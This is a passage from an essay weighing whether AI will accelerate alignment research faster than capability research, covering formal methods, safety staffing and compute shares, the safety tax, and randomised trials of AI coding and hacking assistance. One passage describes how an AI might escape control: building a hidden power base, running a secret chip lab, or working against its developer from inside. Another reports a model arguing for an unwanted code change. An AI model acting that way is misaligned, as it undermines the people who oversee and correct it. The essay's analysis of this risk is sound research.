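A computer could check this reasoning instantly. But the reasoning does not show that a real model's objective is the person's good, that the model is uncertain what that good is, or that it gives her judgement enough weight. A proof of the unique games conjecture would settle it, because the conjecture is about abstract networks, but a theorem about safe AI is useful only if its assumptions hold for the system a company actually builds.

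Researchers often do not know which assumptions or definitions to use. A model's "persona", for example, is the character it displays in conversation. According to Africa, it is unclear whether to define a persona as a state the model tends to return to, a hidden variable behind its behaviour, or a cluster of similar patterns of activity inside it. An AI could propose twenty definitions, but someone would still have to judge which one captures what people are worried about, and a proof checker cannot make that judgment.

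Even a good formal idea may be slow to become a working safeguard. Africa says research on debate at Google DeepMind progressed slowly despite very strong teams with access to automation. The researchers ran into problems that were hard to foresee. For example, the judges on an AI jury gave verdicts that were too similar, which defeats much of the purpose of having several judges.

Mathematicians make a related complaint about their own field. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) recalls that one of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the preliminaries right. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that Terence Tao published on his blog (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but they call "conceptual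 understanding and insight" the primary goal (quoted in Lior Pachter, *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, 2026). They object that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new ideas. For alignment, an unreadable proof would matter less than an unclear theorem, because people can rely on a computer to check the proof but have to understand for themselves what it proves.

Some readers of Kumar's argument doubted that there was much to prove. One wrote that basically no well-defined mathematical problems had solutions that would help much with the dangers of advanced AI, and that turning a scientific or philosophical problem into a mathematical one was usually most of the work. Another said that alignment needed better concepts more than it needed guarantees. Kumar agreed that concepts were what was missing, but replied that being able to prove things quickly would help people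 find them. A theorist who can learn within minutes what follows from a definition can reject a bad one the same day and try another. Kumar thought that this would help more with problems such as breaking a neural network down into understandable parts than with moral questions that are far from any mathematical form.

This reply is plausible, and Moshkovitz's experience lends it some support. She imagined that mathematics would become heavenly for people with vision, because AI could help them check and carry out their ideas. But while faster proofs make it easier to discover that a theory is inconsistent or has absurd implications, they make it only a little easier to discover that it is about the wrong thing, because a definition can have all the consequences a theorist hoped for and still fail to describe a real model.

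Africa's forecast may be too pessimistic. In March 2026 he tentatively expected the automation of well-scoped mathematical work to lag 6–12 months behind that of experimental machine learning. Seven months later, AI had proved the unique games conjecture. His prediction that AI will not greatly speed up formalisation within 18 months could be just as wrong, and he lists sudden advances in checking claims about alignment among the things that could overturn it. But the proof came in an area where success is easy to check, so it is weaker evidence about formalisation, where success is harder to check.

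### Whether theory favours safety

Kumar's argument also requires theory to help safety more than capability. One commenter gave a reason to expect this. Developers can make models more capable by trying many things and keeping what works, without knowing why. But a safeguard against a dangerous AI may have to work the first time, so theory is much more useful there. Engineers have in fact built most of modern AI with little help from theory.

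Geoffrey Irving, Alex HT and colleagues take a similar view in *Sequent*. They think the experimental programmes at AI companies are unlikely, before a superintelligence is trained, to give anyone confidence that things will go well. They are therefore starting a nonprofit to automate research that combines theory with experiments. They expect theory to make automation easier, because it gives researchers a better way to decide which of many AI-generated directions are promising.

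But capability researchers can use theorems too. A commenter on Kumar's post suggested that a full mathematical account of how neural networks learn might lead to better training methods. The results of October 2026 include a faster way to multiply large matrices, the operation that takes up most of the computation in training a model. The number of steps now grows as the size of the matrix to the power 2.25, instead of about 2.37. This will probably not make training cheaper, since earlier methods of this kind were faster only for matrices far larger than any in use. But it does show that capability research has problems, such as multiplying matrices in fewer steps, that are stated precisely enough for a proof-finding AI to work on, which is not true of a safety goal like making a model honest.

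The argument also depends on timing. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Josh Snider (2026) calls it lucky for safety that AI reached superhuman research ability before it could act independently in the wider world. He was responding to people who saw the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a bad sign because they expected models that make such leaps in mathematics to make them soon in AI research. Snider expects this too. If they are right, AI could be much better at proofs than at capability research for only a short time, and safety researchers will benefit from that period only if they have good problems ready.

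Safety researchers can do some of the groundwork in advance. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that theory far from practical use today can still give later AI systems a starting point for developing working alignment techniques. Humans would contribute by choosing the questions, the part of the work that AI is slowest to take over. How much of this work gets done before the tools arrive depends on the number of people that companies and funders pay to do it.

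## The view that staff, computing power and money decide the balance

On the third view, the relative pace of safety and capability work depends mainly on how many people each field employs, how much compute it gets and which models its researchers can use. Whether a coding agent is somewhat better at one kind of work than the other matters less. If a company has nine capability researchers for every safety researcher, it will still have that imbalance after it gives them all a better agent.

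### Equal uplift from an unequal start

Suppose the company has 10 safety researchers and 90 capability researchers, and AI makes each of them four times as productive. The safety team now does the work of 40 people and the capability team the work of 360. The ratio is still 1 to 9, but the difference has grown from the work of 80 people to the work of 320.

The difference matters if capability research keeps creating problems for safety researchers to solve. Suppose every 9 researcher-years of capability work produce one new danger, and each danger takes 2 researcher-years of safety work to deal with. Before the tools arrive, 10 new dangers appear each year and the safety team deals with 5, so the backlog grows by 5 a year. If the tools quadruple both groups' output, 40 dangers appear each year and the safety team deals with 20. The team still handles half of them, but the backlog now grows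 by 20 a year.

Moving 10 people from capability to safety would change the ratio to 1 to 4 (80 people's work against 320). If nobody moved, the safety team's uplift would have to rise from 4 to 9 to reach that ratio, while the capability team's stayed at 4. A manager can reassign 10 people within months, although they may take a while to become good at their new jobs. Nobody knows how to more than double one team's uplift without doing the same for the other.

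### The safety tax

The *safety tax* is the extra expense or delay of building an AI system safely instead of by the quickest route. Progress in most technologies doesn't change people's ability to bear such a tax. As the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt points out, better solar power doesn't help anyone do more research or sign better treaties. AI might help with both, and it will probably end up doing most of the research in both capability and safety. The amount of useful work in each field will then depend on how much money the field gets and how well AI can do research in that field.

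Suppose a system is safe only if its developer does one unit of safety research for every four units of capability research. The share of the research budget that must go to safety then depends on how much AI increases the amount of research a dollar buys in each field.

| Research per dollar, compared with no automation | Share of budget needed for safety |
|---|---|
| Same as before in both fields | 20% |
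| Four times as much in both | 20% |
| Four times as much in capability, twice as much in safety | 33% |
| Twice as much in capability, four times as much in safety | 11% |

The tax therefore rises if capability research is automated first and falls if safety research is. The developer can still put the extra resources into safety, but rivals that don't will have more left for capability research.

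Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He thinks a system about as clever as a human would struggle to become an existential threat, because it would find it hard to build its own power base. A secret AI laboratory would need more chips than it could easily hide, and if it worked against its developer from inside the company, staff would be looking for signs of this. By the time AI is far beyond human ability, researchers will probably have found designs that think safely by construction and need little supervision. Between these two levels, AI is already very dangerous, and ways of making it safe that take few resources may not exist yet.

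The middle period is also when automation is most likely to be uneven. Today, people extend AI to new fields at human speed, so no field can get too far ahead. A strong superintelligence could probably automate every field, and progress in each would depend largely on how much compute people gave that field. Between those stages, AI might do some kinds of research at a superhuman level and others badly. Cotton-Barratt thinks capability research is more likely to be one of the kinds AI does well, because its metrics are better, though he says he isn't very confident in this account as a whole.

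One reader doubted that the tax would fall so reliably later. He thought that even a superintelligence that did what its developers intended would have only a 30 or 40% chance of being competent at philosophy without special effort on their part. If recognising a safe design takes philosophical judgement, safety research could stay behind for longer than Cotton-Barratt expects.

### How many people work on safety

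No leading AI company appears to publish how its researchers are split between safety and capability work. The best public count, Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, covers only safety. It estimates that about 600 people were working full-time in technical safety in September 2025, twice as many as in 2022, and another 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy.

McAleese found organisations with the help of Google's Gemini and estimated their staff from their websites. He estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. The list contains at least one duplicate, Apart Research, entered once with 10 staff and once with 40, but the total is probably still too low. A reader who works on technical safety at a university objected that many people do such research outside self-described safety organisations.

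Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026), a short news summary, puts Anthropic's whole staff at roughly 5,000 people in June 2026. Dividing McAleese's 40 by this number would be a mistake, because the two counts are nine months apart and the 5,000 presumably include many people in sales, law and other jobs outside safety and capability research.

In McAleese's best-fitting curve, the number of technical safety workers grows by 21% a year. Demand seems to be rising faster. Vacancies related to AI safety rose by 91% in the 12 months to about October 2026, according to LinkedIn data in InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), but LinkedIn's category is broad enough to include policy analysts who work on child protection. Vacancies for experts who install AI in customers' businesses rose faster, by 226%.

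More money does not quickly produce more safety researchers. METR had 31 staff in McAleese's count and 35 in August 2026, although it was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to grow but could not find enough talented people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). If other safety groups are in the same position, larger budgets will help them only slowly, and tools that make their existing staff more productive will matter more.

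### Compute and spending

The most direct figure available is Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026. EconoTimes reported that AI-driven research used about 12% in the same week, twice the share for safety, though some of that research may have been safety work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track compute allocation, along with how much of the research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents.

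The 6% is Anthropic's own estimate for a single week, which may not be typical. Some of the other 94% may not be capability work. Since many safety experiments need few chips, safety may have a larger share of Anthropic's researchers than of its compute. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to publish a comparable figure.

Total spending is easier to find than spending on safety. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. Safety got about $580 million of this if its share of the money matched its 6% share of compute, which nobody outside the company can check. That would be a lot of money for a field with so few specialists, even though it is a small share of the budget.

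These budgets are growing quickly. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Both sums presumably include chips used to serve customers.

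If Anthropic kept safety's share of compute at 6% while its compute spending quadrupled each year, and its safety staff grew by 21% a year, the rate McAleese found for the field, the compute budget per safety researcher would more than triple every year. Safety work would soon be limited more by a shortage of researchers than by a shortage of compute, unless AI agents could do much of the work.

Published research is a weaker guide to how companies divide their effort. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a Gemini model to classify the titles of 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. By this measure, safety's share had been falling steadily at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, but the fall at Anthropic may just mean its product teams now post more. In the LessWrong discussion *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a commenter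 objected that companies publish little of their work on their most advanced language models. He also pointed out that Google DeepMind is free to publish the large amount of other science it does, which makes its safety share look smaller.

### Who gets the strongest models

Researchers with equal skill and funding may still have different tools. Staff at AI companies can use unreleased models and run far more copies of their models than outsiders can. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's guess that companies run their AIs with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. Wildeford did not show how he got this number, and a well-funded safety group can afford much more compute than an ordinary user. But an outside group that can pay for only one attempt at a task will get less from the same model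 than a company team that can pay for fifty.

This inequality affects safety more than capability work if most safety researchers work outside the companies. In McAleese's count, only 90 of the 620 people at active technical organisations worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta. If AI gave those 90 an uplift of 4 and the other 530 an uplift of 2, the average for safety researchers would be 2.3, even with tools that are equally good at safety and capability work. The average would be higher if McAleese missed many safety researchers inside companies.

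Safety researchers at an AI company may have the same unreleased model as their capability colleagues, in which case the balance depends on how many tokens (the units of text by which companies meter AI use) each team is allowed to use. Outside researchers must first get access to such a model. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators working inside the company access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, but this would not by itself give other safety groups better tools for their research.

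### The pace of organisations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a related position about society as a whole in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the speed of AI progress will. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

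Kapoor and colleagues classify views of AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. Many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's strongest critics, rate the potential high and the obstacles low. They expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles, so they either celebrate faster progress or concentrate on slowing it. People with the opposite combination of views want to protect existing institutions from disruption. Kapoor and colleagues take both the potential and the obstacles seriously, and have founded a research organisation, STABL, to work on the obstacles.

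Medicine is their main example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but patients still have to wait years for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues want people to ask next how to speed up trials without making them less safe. New safeguards face a similar delay because they take time to install and regulate. The three researchers regard alignment as only one of many defences and call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected.

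If they are right, the balance depends on staff at regulators, hospitals and software maintainers as well as on the number of alignment researchers. Slow adoption would also leave more time to prepare for dangers that depend on many people using AI, but not for the theft of model weights or for an AI that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. This fits the argument from checkability and is a reason to doubt that AI will speed up safety and capability work equally.

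### How large a gap resources could offset

The main objection to the third view is that a large enough gap between capability and safety automation would outweigh any plausible shift of resources. A company can give safety research at most all of its staff and chips, but no such limit applies to how far capability uplift could exceed safety uplift.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Progress depends on both because researchers come up with ideas and need chips to test them. In this model, doubling labour without adding compute makes progress only about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55).

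Suppose the formula holds for both fields, and safety starts with 6% of a company's research staff and compute while capability has the rest. The table shows the share safety would need to keep the pace relative to capability that it would have if both fields had equal uplifts.

| Capability uplift ÷ safety uplift | Share needed if staff and compute both move | Share of compute needed if staff stay put |
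|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 9% | 13% |
| 5 | 13% | 31% |
| 20 | 25% | 71% |
| 100 | 45% | 95% |

With a fivefold gap, for example, safety falls behind by a factor of 5^0.55 = 2.4. The company can make up for this by raising the ratio of safety to capability resources by the same factor, from 6:94 to about 13:87. If it moves only chips, it needs a much larger shift, because extra chips are a poor substitute for researchers.

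A company could choose to offset a fivefold gap. Offsetting a hundredfold gap would mean giving up almost half of its capability research, and its competitors probably wouldn't do the same. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for a stock market listing, describes Anthropic's core business plan as having AI improve AI, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, so the obstacle to offsetting such a gap is competition rather than a shortage of money.

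Today's gap is probably much smaller than a hundredfold. METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. If faster labour explained all of this, the formula implies a capability uplift of about 3.5. Even if safety researchers had gained nothing from AI, safety would need only about 11% of staff and compute to make up the difference. Tadepalli thinks AI caused less than half of the acceleration, because Anthropic also had good reason to expand its research compute. That would make the gap even smaller.

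But if Cotton-Barratt is right about the middle period, the gap could widen just as the safety tax peaks. A fixed 6% share would then cover a shrinking fraction of the safety work that each advance in capability requires.

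## What controlled trials show about gains by task and skill

The size of the uplift gap that companies would have to offset depends on who gains from AI and on which tasks. The most reliable evidence comes from randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly choose which people may use AI, or which tasks they may use it on. With enough people or tasks, the two groups will be about equal in skill or difficulty, so a large difference in time or output probably comes from the AI.

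Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of AI assistance on safety and capability researchers, but the existing trials cover novices and experts, familiar and unfamiliar code, and tasks within and just beyond the models' ability. If safety and capability teams differ in their mix of people and tasks, these results give some idea of which would gain more.

### Early trials and the advantage of novices

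Early versions of GitHub Copilot suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. In one of the first trials, Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot took about 56% less time, making them about 2.3 times as fast. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, consider this a poor guide to ordinary work because the task was very basic, developers could see the automatic tests they had to pass, and the model had probably been trained on many similar programs.

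Cui and colleagues pooled three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. Developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). The abstract, as Lenz reproduces it, gives a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true increase could plausibly be between about 6% and 46%. Copilot raised the weekly number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) by 13–22% at Microsoft and by 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. Becker and colleagues point out that these counts can rise without productivity rising, because developers may split the same work into more pieces.

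Economists and management researchers have also compared workers of different skill levels in other jobs. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant, Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied consultants, and Otis and colleagues studied small businesses in Kenya. The figures for support agents and business owners come from Imas's *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (2026), and those for consultants come from ZR Research's *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026).

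| Study | People and tool | Effect on the less skilled | Effect on the more skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support agents, with an assistant that suggested replies | 30–35% more productive | Top fifth barely faster, with slightly lower quality |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants, with GPT-4 on tasks it could do well | 43% better | 17% better |
| Otis and colleagues | 640 business owners, with an adviser built on GPT-4 | About 8% worse | Revenue more than 15% higher |

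*Verified, not generated* (2026) explains that the support assistant had learned from the conversations of successful agents and so passed their methods on to newcomers. Agents who already used those methods had little to learn from it. Noy and Zhang likewise found that ChatGPT helped weaker writers most on professional writing tasks.

In the Kenyan trial, business owners chose what to ask the AI adviser. The weaker owners asked about harder and more open-ended problems, on which the advice was less useful. On average, the adviser had no effect.

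Dell'Acqua and colleagues also set a task that was just beyond GPT-4's ability. Consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. Such a task can look no harder than one the model does well. ZR Research quotes the lead author's explanation that people would "switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

Imas argues that AI narrows the gap between more and less skilled workers when researchers assign a clear task that AI can do, but tends to favour skilled workers when people choose their own tasks or have to judge AI's answers. A 2024 trial at Google fits this. According to State of AI's *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity*, 96 engineers worked on a complex C++ task, and those with AI were 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. More experienced developers gained more. Imas thinks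 this is probably because checking AI-written code and fitting it into a larger program takes judgement.

Short laboratory tasks seem to overstate the gains available at work. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) combined 16 estimates from 14 studies of programmers published between 2022 and 2025. They expressed every effect in standard deviations so they could average results about time and output together. The average gain was a moderate 0.33. It was 0.73 in laboratories, 0.19 inside companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two figures did not differ significantly from zero.

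Maier and colleagues found no significant difference in gains between students and experienced developers, but with so few studies they could easily have missed one. The average gain also did not rise as newer studies were added, even though the models had improved. This is only weak evidence that better models don't help, because the average still includes all the older studies.

Trials are also difficult to compare because two that seem to disagree may have measured different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity in the literature, of which a typical study uses five.

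### METR's 2025 trial of experienced developers

Becker and colleagues at METR studied how AI affects experts working on their own projects. They recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The average project had about 1.1 million lines of code and very high standards for accepting new code.

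Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes reviewers requested. Because they had defined the tasks before the random assignment, they could not make AI look productive by counting one task as three.

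The tasks varied a lot in difficulty, so METR used the developers' predictions to adjust for it. In simplified form, the model is:

log(time taken) = *a* + *b* × (1 if AI was available, otherwise 0) + *c* × log(predicted time without AI)

The number *b* is the difference in log time between AI and non-AI tasks after adjusting for difficulty. The percentage change in time is e^*b* − 1, so a *b* of 0.174 means AI tasks take 19% longer.

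Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

One participant, Domenic, has described how this could happen. He is the only active maintainer of jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, and he completed nine tasks with AI and ten without. The agent's code kept breaking his project's conventions, even with examples in neighbouring folders, so he had to check everything and rewrite his instructions. One model kept trying to add a constant that was not in the official specification, and generated arguments for it when he objected. On the tasks without AI, he simply wrote code he knew well. He found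 working with the agent more engaging, like a game, but did not think it was faster.

METR examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. It found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear evidence either way on the other nine. Inexperience with the tools is a plausible cause, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Domenic doubted that this mattered much, because Cursor's agent was easy to learn.

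Borg et al. (2025) had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, work on a web application. Those who used AI to add a feature took 30.7% less time at the median, and habitual AI users seemed to gain considerably more. This comparison was observational, so habitual users may also have differed in other ways. In the randomised part of the study, other developers then extended the code without AI. They were neither clearly slower nor clearly faster on code written with AI, so the initial time savings did not seem to create extra work later.

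Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed down experts who were working on code they knew very well, one task at a time, with the tools of early 2025. They do not claim that AI slows down developers in general. People at AI companies who estimate their own gains may be as wrong as these developers were.

### The repeat trial and the refusal to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as developers were moving to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The published results cover more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial (METR, 2026).

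| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both groups in the second trial were faster with AI on average, but both intervals include zero, so these figures alone do not establish any gain. METR still believes that AI probably sped up the developers, and by more than was measured, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were missing from the data.

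METR's trial required developers to do about half of their tasks without AI. A growing share of developers refused to do this, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Those who stayed out probably expected the most from AI. One developer who did join compared doing too much by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

The developers who joined then chose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

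Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on six of them and by 80% on the other four.

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary tasks | 12 | 11.4 | 5% |
| Four tasks that suit AI | 8 | 1.6 | 80% |
| All ten | 20 | 13 | 35% |

If she submits only the six ordinary tasks, the trial will show a saving of 5%, however carefully METR randomises them. Randomisation makes the tasks inside the trial comparable, but it can't account for the tasks she leaves out.

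Some developers also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon their longest tasks when they can't use AI, the average time without AI falls and AI looks less useful. METR's adjustment for predicted difficulty can correct only part of this bias, because developers may give up on tasks that turn out harder than they predicted.

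Agents also made time hard to measure. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on something else while it runs. If she counts the same hour towards both tasks, she will report two hours of work when only one has passed.

Other problems could make the gain look too large. Some developers said agents had changed which tasks they attempted, so a large gain in speed might bring only a small gain in value. Some also wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. METR judged these problems less serious and still regards its result as a probable lower bound. The refusals seemed to involve only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. In its *february 2026 progress report* (2026), METR describes the acceleration from recent models as material but says its method of measuring it is no longer reliable.

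*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the published data to measure how much the gains varied. If AI helps all developers about equally on every task, it doesn't matter much which developers or tasks are missing from the data. AI cut task time by 6% over the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted it would save them at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The largest estimated time saving for any one developer was 25%.

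TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the cases with the largest gains, which raised the overall saving to about 20%. This estimate is rough, since TFD gave no margins of error and deliberately made choices that favoured large gains.

Even a 20% time saving makes work only 1.25 times as fast. The overall gain could be much larger, but only if the tasks missing from the trial account for most of the work. Suppose AI saves 6% of the time on the tasks in the trial, and the missing tasks would take half of all working hours without AI. Even if AI did the missing tasks instantly, the total saving would be 53%, making work just over twice as fast. If the missing tasks would instead take nine-tenths of the hours, and AI did them in a tenth of the time, as with the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks, work would be more than five times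 as fast. The data cannot rule this out because they contain no information about the tasks that developers kept back.

METR is considering other designs, such as paying more for a shorter, more intensive trial or giving everyone the same tasks. It could also have each developer use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. That would remove most of the reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people would probably refuse to join.

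### Trials on research and security tasks

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial on a task that safety and capability researchers share. Participants ran the code behind a published paper to reproduce its results. The trial used 20 papers from machine learning and the social sciences, and each attempt was limited to three hours. People who worked with an agent took less than half as long as people who worked alone, a statistically significant difference.

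The true gain was probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without AI hit the time limit and the calculation excludes the extra hours they would have needed. But the trial was small, so the estimate is rough.

Nadgir's participants had newer tools than the developers in METR's first trial, but they were also working with other people's code, while METR's developers had known theirs for years. An agent that can read an unfamiliar program in a minute helps a newcomer more than a maintainer, so comparing the two trials doesn't show how much of the difference in results is due to the tools and how much to familiarity.

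One security trial, which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND, directly compares people of different skill. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had 157 people attempt three chains of hacking exercises between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

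On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical training. With AI, novices completed exercises 2.2 times as fast and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, counting only those who finished. Neither speedup was statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, so AI seems to have helped them mainly to get started. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Half of the people who used AI had some requests refused, which slowed them down.

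This result was out of date within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) tested Claude Code on the same exercises, using models available in April 2026. With simple instructions that contained no security knowledge, the agent solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. RAND did not repeat the trial with people, but it concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now solve exercises that had defeated technically trained participants. The user's skill makes little difference on a task that an agent can do alone.

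A contest run by the training company Hack The Box suggests the opposite. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without them competed on 36 security challenges over three days. According to Channel Insider's *Hack the Box*, elite teams with agents completed challenges 312% faster than those without, or about four times as fast. Some weaker teams with agents were 12.5% slower, because the agents got stuck in loops and nobody corrected them.

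However, which skill level gains more depends on the measure. The solve rate of AI-assisted teams was 3.2 times that of other teams overall, but only 1.7 times among the top 5%. Top teams would solve many of the challenges without AI, so they have more room to gain in speed than in the number solved. The contest is much weaker evidence than the RAND trial, because teams chose whether to use agents, and those that did may have been better prepared.

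### Whether novices still gain most

The largest study of agents and expertise seems to contradict the early trials. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, rated how expert the user seemed at that task, and judged whether the session had succeeded, using evidence such as passing tests.

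Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and intermediate and more advanced users in 28–33%. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of a problem was nearly as useful as mastery. An expert's instruction typically led the agent to take 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. When something went wrong, experts still succeeded in 15% of sessions and novices in 4%.

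These figures do not show that experts gain more from AI, because they include no comparison with people working without it. Suppose that without AI, novices would succeed 1% of the time and experts 20%. Success rates of 15% for novices and 33% for experts with AI would then be gains of 14 and 13 points. The expertise ratings may also be partly circular, because the model rated people lower if Claude had to correct them, and a session that goes badly could make its user look less expert.

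Randomised trials from 2026 measure gains more directly, though not among programmers. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reduced the difference in performance between people with more and less education, but the difference in underlying skill remained when they later worked without AI. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), participants taught themselves a technical subject. How well they could draw out, filter and check AI's answers predicted how much it helped them, while their grades and prior knowledge did not. Those who were bad at this gained little or did worse.

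*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes a study of 78 workers at IG Group, a financial trading company, including marketing specialists and software developers who tried work outside their own roles. In the study, AI made it easier to attempt such work but did not bring people up to the level of those whose job it was.

The early pattern therefore still holds for tasks that AI can do well with little direction. It is much less dependable when someone has to decide what the agent should do and notice when it has gone wrong. As agents improve, more tasks become like the RAND exercises, where even a novice can leave the work to the agent. But people then give agents longer and less clearly defined tasks, which again require judgement.

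### What this could mean for safety teams

The early trials might suggest that experts gain little from AI, and both safety and capability teams consist largely of experts. This would affect the balance between the fields only if the two kinds of team differ in their mix of skill levels, and even then the effect would probably be small.

Suppose AI saves novices 40% of their time and experts 10%. If novices do a fifth of the work in a safety team and two-fifths in a capability team, the safety team saves 16% of its time and the capability team 22%. The capability team's speedup factor is only about 8% larger, even though novices do twice the share of its work and save four times as much time as experts.

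A difference in tasks could matter more, because someone can be an expert on how models deceive people and a novice at running experiments on hundreds of chips. In Anthropic's data, people outside software occupations reached verified success in 29% of the sessions that produced code, compared with 34% for software workers. An alignment theorist who used to need an engineer to test an idea may now test it with an agent. Safety teams could gain more than capability teams if they contain more people like this.

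The kind of code may also favour alignment research. Alignment researchers often write a small program for one experiment and then discard it, while engineers who maintain a company's training software work in a large codebase with strict standards. Domenic thought an agent's bad style hardly mattered in new or throwaway projects. If so, agents should help with alignment experiments more than with training software or with security fixes in old code. But the new developers in METR's second trial, who came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, seemed to gain less than the returning developers. The intervals are too wide and the selection too strong for this to settle the question.

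The consultants who did worse with AI are a more worrying precedent. The people running that study knew the correct answer to the task, so they could detect the harm. Alignment research often has no known answer to compare results with. A trial that measured only time would record a speed gain even if AI had led the alignment researchers to a wrong conclusion.

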